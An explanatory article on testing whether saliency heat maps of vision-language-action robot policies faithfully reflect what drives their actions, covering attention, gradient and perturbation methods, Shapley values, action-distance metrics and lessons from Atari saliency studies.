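# Testing whether saliency explanations of vision-language-action policies are faithful

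## What these policies do and what their heat maps show

A vision-language-action policy, or VLA, is a neural network that maps camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's own state to robot actions. Engineers typically start with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web data to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting policy can control an arm from a plain sentence, but people can't tell why the arm moved left by reading the network's billions of weights. Saliency methods try to provide part of the explanation. They use the trained network to compute a heat map, an image overlay that scores each region by its supposed importance to an action. A heat map can look sensible even when its scores don't reflect how much each region influenced the action.

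### One control step

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes a representative layout. A vision encoder takes a 224-by-224-pixel image from a camera facing the table and produces 256 patch embeddings, each a list of numbers corresponding to one square of a 16-by-16 grid over the image. A projector network converts these embeddings into tokens, the units in which a language model receives its input. An instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" adds a handful of tokens, and the robot's state (joint angles, gripper opening) adds one. A second camera on the wrist brings the number of image tokens to 512.

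The sequence then passes through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, a token takes in information from other tokens, in proportions called attention weights that the network computes for every input. The vision encoder works the same way and has already mixed a lot of information between tokens, so the token at the cup's position may also carry information about the rest of the table. After the last layer, the network reads an action from the slots reserved for it. For a single arm, this is commonly seven numbers per timestep: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. The robot executes the action, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

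Policies differ in which inputs they use and how those inputs can affect the actions. The original OpenVLA predicts actions from only one camera image and the instruction, without the robot state. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) takes two or three images and processes the robot state and the actions with a separate, smaller set of weights, called the "action expert". The action tokens can attend to all the inputs, but the image and instruction tokens cannot attend to the state. The joint angles can therefore affect the actions without passing through any image token.

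Most current policies also output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, each time they are queried. Kim and colleagues use chunks of 8 actions in simulation and 25 on a two-armed robot that runs at 25 actions a second, and they execute the full chunk before querying the network again. π0 predicts 50 actions but, depending on the robot, runs 16 of them over 0.8 seconds or 25 over half a second before the next query. New images don't affect the motion until that query. A heat map therefore covers everything the robot does between queries, which may be a full second of movement, long enough for the gripper to travel from open air to the rim of the cup. Whoever computes the map has to choose whether its scores apply to the first action in the chunk, the last, or some average.

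### How the network produces an action

*OpenVLA* (2024) treats actions as text. For each of the seven numbers in an action, it divides the range found in the training data, leaving out the extreme 1% at either end, into 256 equal bins. Each bin replaces one of the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary, and the network picks bins one after another, as it would pick words. The network assigns a probability to every bin, which gives a saliency method a convenient target. But this approach makes actions coarse and slow. Kim and colleagues measured about four actions a second on a data-centre graphics card.

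Direct regression predicts the action values without bins. Kim and colleagues replaced the word-picking layer with a small network that outputs the numbers, trained it to minimise the average absolute difference from the demonstrated action (the L1 loss), and had it produce the whole chunk of actions in one pass. The same input gives the same output every time, apart from numerical jitter.

Flow matching and diffusion start from random noise. The policy draws a chunk of meaningless numbers and reshapes it over several steps into a usable motion. In π0 each step follows the rule

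$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

where $A^{\tau}$ is the half-finished chunk, $o$ is the observation (images, instruction and state), and $v_\theta$ is the correction that the network computes from both. The progress variable $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 in ten steps of $\delta = 0.1$. The observation enters at every step, so a region of the image could matter early, when the chunk takes its rough shape, and hardly at all later. Randomness creates a more practical nuisance. Two queries on an identical image can return different chunks, and a tester who blanks out the cup and sees the action move must rule out that the noise moved it, either by reusing the same draw or by averaging over many. Newer variants complicate this further. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the noise with the actions the robot has just executed, which turns recent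 motion into one more input that no image overlay can show.

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as moving from discrete tokens towards continuous generation. Kim and colleagues compared ways of generating actions on simulated tasks, using the same base model and one camera throughout. The original recipe succeeded in 76.5% of trials, parallel prediction of discrete chunks in 90.2%, regression in 95.3% and diffusion in 95.4%. Success rates alone therefore don't settle the choice between regression and diffusion, which differ mainly in speed. Regression took 0.07 seconds per chunk, while diffusion took 1.9 seconds with its full 50 steps. Similar success rates also don't show whether two policies use the same parts of the image.

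### What imitation rewards

These policies learn mostly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, the system records what the cameras and joints registered at each moment together with what the person did next, and training adjusts the weights until the network reproduces those choices. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\, o_t,\, \ell)\sim \mathcal{D}}\; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

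Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the demonstrated chunk $a_{t:t+H}$ as probable as possible, given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$, on average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

Nothing in that expression refers to the cup. If the cup stood in the same place in every demonstration, the arm's starting pose and the sentence predict the reach just as well as the cup's pixels do, and the policy can score equally well on the objective using either. A shortcut is a cue like this, which predicts the right action in the training data but isn't what the task depends on. Kim and colleagues ran into one on their two-armed robot. When they removed a mechanism they had added to feed the instruction directly into the image features, the policy went for the object named in the instruction only 33% of the time, the rate expected from choosing randomly among three objects. They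 attributed this to spurious cues in the images.

### Four policies and a benchmark

OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 970,000 robot episodes, is the standard open example of a policy that outputs discrete action tokens. OpenVLA-OFT is the same model after fine-tuning with Kim and colleagues' recipe, and it predicts chunks of actions by direct regression. Physical Intelligence built π0.5 to work in homes absent from its training data. The model first generates a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then uses flow matching to compute a chunk of actions from the images, the robot's state and that subtask. A region of the image can therefore affect the movement both directly and by changing the subtask. *HWAM* (2026) already lists a successor, π0.7. In April, NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, a 3-billion-parameter model for humanoid robots, which it licenses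 for commercial work such as packaging and inspection. GR00T N1.7 keeps the two-part design of *GR00T N1* (2025), in which a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a diffusion transformer combines its output with the robot's state and turns noise into motor commands.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulator benchmark that Kim and colleagues used for the comparison above. It contains 130 tasks in four suites, with 50 human demonstrations per task, and the simulator counts a trial as a success once a list of conditions holds, for instance that the bowl is on the plate. Two of the suites show why a heat map that highlights the right object may be little evidence of how the policy chose its action. In LIBERO-Spatial, the scene holds two identical bowls that differ only in their location or their relation to other objects, so a policy that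 used the bowl's pixels and ignored the surroundings could not know which one to lift. In LIBERO-Goal, every task has the same objects in the same arrangement, so the opening image is nearly useless for telling tasks apart and the policy needs the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, given a wrist camera and the robot's state, averages 97.1% on the four suites that Kim and colleagues tested, but that score does not show which parts of its input it relies on.

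### Heat maps, plausible and faithful

Saliency methods for VLAs fall into three families. Attention methods measure how strongly the network's action slots, or other tokens, attend to each image patch. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each part of the input. Perturbation methods cover or blur parts of the image, run the policy again and record how much the predicted action changes. All three produce the same kind of heat map, with warm colours over some regions and cold colours over the rest, so a viewer cannot tell from the map alone which method was used.

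Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. A robot policy's heat map is faithful to the degree that it shows what the action depended on.

In an invented example, a robot has the instruction about the cup and the plate, and the heat map highlights the cup, with a fainter patch around the gripper. Most people would say that the policy has found its target. Someone then takes the cup off the table, leaves the arm where it was and queries the policy again. The policy predicts almost the same chunk of actions, moving the arm forward and down and closing the gripper on nothing. The heat map was highly plausible, but it wrongly identified the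 cup as something the reach depended on.

Something similar has happened on a real robot, though without a heat map. In a scooping task, Kim and colleagues watched RDT-1B, another VLA, miss the bowl and go on to pour the ingredients into empty space. They suspected that it relied too heavily on the robot's state and too little on its cameras. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the actions keep a similar trend even after researchers mask the images completely, and other work in which attention lands mostly on the background. The images may still correct the last centimetre of a reach even if they did not determine its general course. A heat map could then correctly show what guided the correction but be wrong about what guided the rest of the reach.

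A faithful map can also look implausible. If a policy relies on the edge of the table, a faithful map highlights that edge, and a viewer is likely to dismiss it as noise. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that faithfulness tests should not use human judgement or human-made labels, because such labels encode what the model *ought* to use. Scoring a map by its overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the cup is a natural check in robotics, but it measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues do use such outlines, but to judge the policy. Their Nuisance Mass Ratio is the share of the most important image tokens that falls on things irrelevant to the task, and a high value counts against the policy. That inference requires a faithful map, since otherwise the high value could come from the saliency method as easily as from the policy.

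A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to make better decisions with these explanations, even though the highlights wouldn't show what the classifier based its output on. A robot's heat map could similarly become diffuse shortly before failures, which would make it a decent alarm even if the regions it marked didn't influence the robot's motion.

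Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose, on a given model and task, or within some range of inputs. They think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. Judging by degree seems right for robots too, since a map might be reliable while the arm approaches the cup but useless once the fingers have closed and hide most of the cup from the camera.

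### Who relies on the maps

How much error in a heat map is tolerable depends on how people use it. Developers turn to heat maps when a robot fails, and a misleading map can lead them to collect the wrong data. If the arm keeps missing a cup that the map highlights, the team will probably conclude that the policy has located the cup but grasps it badly, and collect more demonstrations of grasping. If the policy was replaying a memorised reach, those demonstrations will do little good unless the cup's position varies between them. They may even raise the success rate on the old layout and hide the fault.

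Researchers use heat maps as evidence that a policy attends to the right object, and readers naturally infer that the policy will cope when the object moves or the wallpaper changes. An unfaithful map therefore lends support to an untested claim about new scenes. It can also mislead a runtime monitor, which halts a working robot when something looks wrong. The monitor can let a robot keep reaching without using the target if the map always highlights the target anyway, or stop a robot that was doing fine if the map shifts for reasons unrelated to the policy's behavior.

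Some systems act on the heat map without a person looking at it. Zhang and colleagues describe one that uses attention heat maps to find image tokens that supposedly distract the policy, and then prunes them. A wrong score in such a system changes the robot's behaviour directly, because the policy can no longer use a patch that was ranked low by mistake.

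## Stating the claim to be tested

The claim "the robot looked at the cup" is hard to disprove. It fits if the arm reaches the cup, and if the arm misses, one can say that the robot looked at the cup but misjudged the distance. A testable claim has to name the region, the change made to it, the output measured, the time span and the comparison. An example is "On this frame, greying out the cup in both camera images moves the gripper position predicted for the end of the chunk by at least 2 cm, and by more than greying out an equally large patch of bare table does."

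Anyone who can run the policy can check that claim. The patch of table is included for comparison, because a grey square may disturb the network a little wherever it is placed. The claim is about the next action predicted from one stored frame, so a test on recorded frames is enough. Whether the robot would still pick up the cup is a separate question, because after the first altered movement the cameras see a different scene, and the policy may then recover or drift further off.

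### What happened to such claims in Atari games

Researchers drew heat maps for game-playing agents years before VLAs existed. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed the conclusions people drew from them. Of 90 papers, 11 used heat maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 separate claims. All 46 treated a highlighted area as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with any further experiment.

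Some of the claims could hardly have been tested. One paper reported that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it's unclear what observation would count against that. The claim that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route was more useful because it could be tested. The researchers added an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went straight past it. Looser descriptions are still in use, however. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains a heat map by saying that "the agent has focused on Ms PacMan and the pills".

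Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for these claims: some set of objects is salient, therefore the agent has learned some representation, which results in some behaviour. They test the claim by editing the game instead of the picture. They distinguish three kinds of edit, all of which have equivalents for a robot working at a table. A distortion changes pixels but not the scene, such as covering a cup in the image with a grey square. A semantics-preserving edit changes the scene but keeps the relation of interest, such as sliding the cup and plate together. A "fat-hand" edit unintentionally changes other relevant things too. For example, removing the cup also removes its shadow and uncovers whatever was behind it.

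For their own tests, they used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which the experimenter can set the position of every object. They trained a small convolutional network on two games and computed its heat maps in three ways: from gradients, by blurring, and by masking whole objects.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The heat map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that idea were right, the tunnel should stay about equally salient wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency fell on the left and rose on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

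Amidar is a Pac-Man-like game, and there the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to tell how far along its route it was. The experimenters reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or counted it down from 3,000. The agent's reward suffered to differing degrees, typically because it died early, while the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as before. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.274. (The main text calls all but one of these four correlations statistically insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them. They are weak either way, since 0.274 corresponds to less than 8% of the variance.)

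The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. With object-masking maps, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relation, either in ordinary play or when they moved the enemies themselves. With the blurring method, reported in their appendix, nearer enemies scored somewhat higher in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters set the distance, the relation was weak for one of the five enemies and undetectable for the other four. Something else that varied with distance had probably produced most of the correlation in ordinary play.

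Atrey and colleagues conclude from these results that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. A map can suggest a hypothesis, but confirming it requires other evidence. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) cites the study for the view that saliency is not enough to explain such agents because the conclusions are too subjective.

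The verdict seems right about the claims, but it is weaker evidence about whether the maps were faithful. The Breakout network may have responded to a tunnel on the right and not to one on the left, in which case a faithful map would look exactly as it did. In Amidar, the map marked the score as important, and changing the score did hurt the agent. The map could not show how the agent used the score, or which changes would hurt it. The evidence also covers only two games and one type of agent. Still, a robot developer who concludes from a highlighted cup that the policy will follow the cup if it moves is making the same inference as the people who believed the Breakout agent was aiming for tunnels.

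### Necessity and sufficiency

Even a claim about one frame, such as "the policy used the cup", can be ambiguous. It could mean that the cup region is necessary (removing it changes the action) or that it is sufficient (keeping only that region preserves the action).

Suppose a table camera and a wrist camera both show the cup. Blanking either view alone doesn't change the action, but blanking both shifts it by 4 cm. Then neither view is necessary by itself, but at least one of them is. Each is sufficient as long as the instruction and the robot's state stay in place. A method that removes one view at a time gives both a score of 0, and someone reading those scores would wrongly conclude that the policy ignores its cameras.

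Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by sharing out a joint effect. Let $v(S)$ be the number of centimetres of the shift that disappear when the policy keeps the set of views $S$. Here $v$ is 0 with no views, 4 with either one and 4 with both. Among $n$ inputs, which together form the set $N$, input $j$ receives

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

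The calculation starts with every input blank, restores the inputs one at a time, and credits each with the improvement it brings, averaged over every possible order. Whichever of the table and wrist views is restored first gets credit for 4 cm, and the other gets none. Each view therefore averages 2 cm, and the two scores add up to the full effect.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, show that $v$ is a measure of sufficiency, so a Shapley value is the average amount by which an input makes a random set of other inputs more sufficient. They prefer to report necessity and sufficiency directly, as probabilities. The sufficiency of a factor is how often the outcome occurs when the factor is present, $P(y\mid c)$, and its necessity is how often the factor is present when the outcome occurs, $P(c\mid y)$. In the two-camera case, take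 all four combinations of intact and blank views as equally likely, and count the outcome as "unchanged" if the action stays within 1 cm of the original. The action is unchanged in three combinations, including both with the table view intact, so the table view has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 2/3. "At least one view intact" scores 1 on both. These numbers depend on which combinations are included and how often each occurs, so the claim has to specify that too.

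A Shapley value alone does not distinguish redundant views from views that the policy needs together. In each of the three invented policies below, blanking both views shifts the action by 4 cm.

| | Either view is enough | The views add up | Both views needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift when one view is blank | 0 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm |
| Shift when both are blank | 4 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| Shapley value of each view | 2 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm |
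| Interaction | −4 cm | 0 cm | +4 cm |

The last row is the value of both views together minus the values of each alone. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) treats the table and wrist cameras as separate inputs and calculates this kind of interaction between stages of an episode, using task success instead of centimetres. It notes that a negative value is consistent with either redundancy or one input suppressing the other. Researchers can easily publish all four measurements for two views and let readers see the pattern, but they can't publish every combination of hundreds of image patches, so the choice of scoring rule matters more there.

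Statisticians disagree about whether redundant inputs should get any credit. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that two perfectly correlated inputs should each score zero, because dropping either one loses no accuracy. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome. $X_1$ adds nothing once $X_3$ is known, but it still gets a positive Shapley value because it helps when $X_3$ is missing. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) suggests that estimating the importance of one variable among several perfectly correlated ones "should be an impossible inferential task".

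That last objection has less force for a trained policy. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* mostly concerns what a dataset can reveal about the importance of its variables, whereas a tester can blank one camera on a fixed network and see whether the action changes, however similar the two images are. If both views contain the same information but the network uses only one, blanking that one will change the action. But the paper also has an example in which a variable's Shapley value is its squared effect divided by the number of variables, and so approaches zero as that number grows. This is a problem for heat maps. If a cup covers 20 patches and any one of them is enough to locate it, a 4 cm effect gives each patch 0.2 cm, and the cup looks faint. Scoring the cup as a single region would avoid this, which is another reason to fix the region before computing any scores.

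### What the policy uses and what it ought to use

None of these scores measures whether the policy *ought* to use a region. Researchers have to decide that separately for each task. For their Nuisance Mass Ratio, Zhang and colleagues base the decision on what an ideal expert would need. They divide the image into the robot's arm and gripper, the objects and surfaces that the task requires, and everything else, which they call nuisance.

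The division is sensible, but a policy can score well on it for the wrong reason. Consider a policy that replays a memorised reach and uses the image of its own arm to track its progress. Its saliency map would highlight only the arm, which counts as relevant, even though the policy ignores the cup. It would be true that the action depends on the arm, but false that the policy finds the cup. *VLA-Trace* (2026) masks the target object, the gripper, the robot's body and the background separately, so its results at least show which of them the policy needs. Testers should write down the result they expect for each region beforehand. Otherwise they may be tempted to call the effect of masking the table's edge "context" when the robot succeeds and "distraction" when it fails.

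### Choosing what to measure in the action

The result can depend on which numbers in an action chunk go into the action distance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 predicted 16 actions of eight numbers each, and the robot executed the first 8 before querying the policy again. The robot never executed the last 8, so a claim about what it did should leave them out. Averaging over the executed actions can hide a late change, since a mask that moves only the eighth action by 4 cm has an average effect of half a centimetre. When the policy outputs displacements instead of target positions, small changes can add up. Eight displacements that are each 0.5 cm too far left leave the gripper 4 cm off. Summing the displacements and comparing where the gripper ends up is usually clearer.

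Position, rotation and gripper commands also have different units. Suppose that a mask moves the target by 2 cm, turns the wrist by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and switches the gripper command from 0 to 1. With position in metres, the squared changes are 0.0004, 0.01 and 1, so the total is almost entirely about the gripper. With position in millimetres, the first number becomes 400 and the gripper hardly counts. One remedy is to divide each number by its typical spread:

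$$d^2=\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{a_{k,j}-a'_{k,j}}{s_j}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the original action, $a'$ the action after masking, $k$ the step in the chunk, $j$ the component and $s_j$ that component's standard deviation. Kim and Park scale actions in this way, using the spread within one successful run, when they look for the moments at which the robot's behaviour changes. A component that hardly moves in that run has a tiny $s_j$, though, and its jitter can then swamp everything else. Taking the spread from the whole training set is safer, and reporting position, rotation and gripper separately is safer still.

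Seven of the eight numbers in each of Zhang and colleagues' actions are joint angles. An error of 0.05 radians in a joint angle moves the fingertips by about 3.5 cm if the joint is 70 cm away from them, but only 0.5 cm if it is 10 cm away. A distance computed from the raw angles treats both errors as equal, so if the claim is about where the hand goes, the tester should first convert the angles into a hand position.

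#### Using the same starting noise

With a flow-matching policy, the tester should also use the same starting noise before and after masking. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, write such a policy as $a=\pi_\theta(z,o)$, a deterministic function of the starting noise $z$ and the observation $o$. If $z$ is fixed, any difference in the action beyond numerical jitter comes from the mask. *Boltz-Flow* (2026) reports that when a frozen policy gets the same observation with different noise samples, the errors of the chunks it produces vary substantially.

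A mask might matter a lot for one noise sample and little for the next, so one sample is not enough. A reasonable procedure is to draw perhaps 20 samples, use each on both the original and the masked image, and average the 20 distances. The distances between different draws on the original image are also worth reporting, because a 1 cm effect is less impressive if the policy already varies by 3 cm between draws.

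#### Why left and not right

Often we want to know why the policy chose one action instead of a particular alternative. Watson and colleagues, following a tradition in philosophy, argue that explanations always contrast a "fact" with a "foil", even when the outcome is a continuous number. For example, a loan applicant wants to know why her credit score is below 700, but probably doesn't care why it is exactly 680.

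The contrast can change which regions count as important. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) tests heat maps for a robot navigation policy by masking the highlighted regions and measuring how much less probable the chosen action becomes. Suppose a policy gives "left" a probability of 0.6, "right" 0.3 and "stop" 0.1, and masking a doorway changes these to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.55. The probability of "left" has halved, so the doorway counts as important by this test. But "left" is still twice as probable as "right". The doorway therefore affects whether the robot turns or stops, but not which way it turns.

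Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in chess in *Explain Your Move*. In one position, the Stockfish engine moves a bishop to b6, trapping a rook and a queen. Removing White's own queen makes all of White's moves worse by about the same amount, so older saliency methods highlight it, even though it has no part in the trap. Their method, SARFA, gives a piece a high score only if removing it lowers the value of the chosen move relative to the other moves and leaves the relative values of those other moves mostly unchanged. This also gives a low score to a black pawn whose removal would make moving the bishop to b4 more attractive. That low score is reasonable when explaining why the engine chose b6 in general, but the pawn is a large part of why it chose b6 over b4.

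Forty chess players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps and 57% with no map. The result is good evidence that the maps are useful, but not that they are faithful to Stockfish, since a map of what a good player ought to consider would help just as much.

If a VLA outputs discrete tokens, a tester can compare the probabilities of two action bins before and after masking. If it outputs continuous actions, it may be enough to measure the sideways component of the change in the action, or the share of noise draws that send the gripper left.

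### When squared distance can stand for a change in behaviour

Most tests reduce all this to the squared distance between two predicted actions. Zhang and colleagues do so in their Interventional Significance Score, a saliency method based on random masking, and they give a justification. Treat the policy's output as a Gaussian distribution around its predicted action, with mean $\mu_1$ before masking and $\mu_2$ after, and the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is the average of $\log p(a)-\log q(a)$ over actions $a$ drawn from the original distribution $p$, where $q$ is the distribution after masking. Because the variances are equal, the normalising constants cancel:

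$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\Big[\|a-\mu_2\|^2-\|a-\mu_1\|^2\Big]$$

Now write $a-\mu_2$ as $(a-\mu_1)+(\mu_1-\mu_2)$ and expand the square. The term $\|a-\mu_1\|^2$ cancels, and the cross term averages to zero because $a$ is centred on $\mu_1$. What remains is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If two means are 2 cm apart and the spread is 1 cm, the divergence is $4/2=2$. As long as $\sigma$ stays the same, ranking regions by squared distance gives the same order as ranking them by divergence.

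In practice $\sigma$ probably varies. Demonstrators wander by centimetres in open air and by millimetres at the rim of the cup. A 1 cm shift gives a divergence of 0.125 if the spread is 2 cm and 12.5 if it is 2 mm, so equal distances at different moments of a reach may not mean equal changes in behaviour. The distance between means also misses any change from a mask that widens the policy's spread but leaves its mean the same.

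A more serious failure occurs when the policy has two options. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and the cup. The policy passes 5 cm to the left or 5 cm to the right with equal chance, but after masking it always goes straight. The mean sideways movement is zero before and after masking, so the squared distance between the means is also zero, even though the robot now hits the bottle. If each path has a spread of 1 cm, the true KL divergence is about 11.8. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their result to phases in which the policy follows a single dominant course.

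Averaging the distance each draw moves, instead of averaging the actions, detects the collision. If the noise is the same before and after masking, every draw moves by 5 cm. However, this paired distance can also raise a false alarm. If a mask only swaps which noise samples go left and which go right, every draw moves by 10 cm, although the policy still passes on each side half the time. The energy distance gives the right result in both cases. It is twice the average distance between original and masked draws, minus the average distance between two original draws, minus the average distance between two masked draws. Ignoring the small spread, it is $2\times5-5-0=5$ cm for the switch to going straight and $2\times5-5-5=0$ for the harmless swap.

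It is not clear how often VLAs have two such options. Pan and colleagues tested states chosen to be ambiguous. In one, from a simulated task called Push-T that involves pushing a T-shaped block, going left and going right are equally good, but the policy's samples all went to one side. Replacing each random sample with the average of 64 barely reduced success, from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a precise tool-hanging task. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) also finds little evidence of multiple options in standard simulation benchmarks.

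By contrast, *MOSS* (2026) found that in tasks with several valid behaviours, the starting noise increasingly determines which branch the robot takes as it nears a branching point. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) shows that a VLA can succeed or fail in the same scenario depending on the noise. This can happen without two separate options, since small differences between chunks can add up over an episode. On standard benchmarks, then, the distance between means is probably adequate most of the time. But masking the cup may itself create ambiguity, if the policy's actions are aimed at one place in the original image but split between two once the cup is hidden. A tester should therefore plot a few dozen draws for both the original and masked images before relying on the means.

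## How the heat maps are computed

Attention maps take the least computation to make, because the policy already computes attention weights every time it predicts an action. Gradient maps need at least one backward pass through the network, and perturbation maps usually need dozens or hundreds of extra predictions. The three kinds of map also measure different things, so they can differ for the same action even when each is computed correctly.

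### Attention maps

In each transformer layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, write the attention weights of the action tokens as

$$S=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $Q$ holds the queries of the action tokens, $K$ holds the keys of the image, language and action tokens, and $d$ is the length of each key. The softmax makes every row positive with a sum of 1. The entry $S_{ij}$ is the weight with which action token $i$ takes in the value of token $j$. To make a heat map, a tester averages these weights over the action tokens and over the attention heads (parallel copies of the calculation within a layer), keeps the entries for image tokens, and stretches the resulting grid over the picture. This needs no extra predictions, although some fast attention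 routines never store the weights, in which case the tester has to use a slower one.

An attention weight is only the factor that scales a token's value vector before the vectors are summed. A patch with a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.03 to the action token, while a patch with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.2. The raw attention map ranks the first patch higher, even though the second adds the larger vector. It also doesn't account for what later layers do with the information.

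Another problem is that earlier layers have already mixed information between patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace it back:

$$\tilde A^{(l)}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)}+I\right),\qquad R=\tilde A^{(L)}\cdots\tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)}$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ contains the attention of every token to every other token in layer $l$, averaged over heads. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection, which carries each token's previous contents forward. Multiplying the matrices across layers adds up all the routes from a patch to the action.

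Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, patch A puts 90% of its attention on patch B and 10% on itself, while B and the action token each attend only to themselves. In the second, the action token gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2. Raw attention in the second layer scores A four times as high as B. Rollout scores B higher, giving A $0.4\times0.55=0.22$ and B $0.4\times0.45+0.1=0.28$, with the remaining 0.5 assigned to the action token.

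The matrix products take little compute, but the method ignores the sizes of the values, and the equal split between attention and residual connection is only a convention. On a VLA, the tester also has to carry the calculation back through the vision encoder, where much of the mixing happens. This is awkward for OpenVLA, which combines two encoders.

#### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in recurrent networks trained on text tasks. They found that the attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction.

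Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a trained model would not necessarily produce those alternative weights, since Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each input. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, which worked better on some datasets than on others. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation. Both papers mostly concern small networks with a single attention layer, so neither settles the question for a VLA.

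#### Evidence from VLAs

Wang and colleagues studied π0.5 with chunks of 50 actions and found that all the actions in a chunk distributed their attention over the 768 image tokens and 200 language tokens in nearly the same way. This held across tasks and denoising steps. They infer that the later actions rely on increasingly outdated visual information. That is plausible, but the attention weights alone don't establish it, because the action tokens also exchange information with one another and can use the same patch for different purposes. An attention map for the first action in a chunk will therefore look much like the map for the last, whether or not the two actions depend on the same regions.

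They also found that the first language token received an unusually large share of attention in every layer. Yet zeroing the attention to all language tokens sometimes lowered the success rate only slightly, so a token can receive a large attention weight even when the policy hardly needs it.

More direct evidence comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, who changed what happens inside a trained policy and checked whether the attention map registered it. Each transformer layer normally adds an update to the contents of a token. In the last third of the layers, their method, STAR, replaces that update with a running average that includes updates from previous layers. It leaves the learned weights alone. To measure the effect, they covered the target object with the image's average colour and calculated

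$$\mathcal{A}^{l}=\frac{\lVert h^{l}-h^{l}_{\mathrm{masked}}\rVert}{\lVert h^{l}\rVert}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the hidden state (the internal list of numbers) from which the policy produces its action, after layer $l$. At layer 18 of π0.5, covering the object changed this state by 5.6% of its length without STAR and by 8.7% with it. Covering a background area of similar size, or the same number of scattered pixels, had roughly half as much effect in both cases. The attention maps at layers 13, 16 and 18, however, looked similar with and without STAR, and the share of attention on the object stayed close to its old value.

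The policy's internal state became about one and a half times as sensitive to the object, while the attention map barely changed. This shows that an attention map may not reflect a change in what the state depends on. The size of the increase needs some caution, because STAR carries updates forward from layers that respond more strongly to the object, which almost guarantees a larger response in the late layers. A change in the hidden state also doesn't necessarily change the action.

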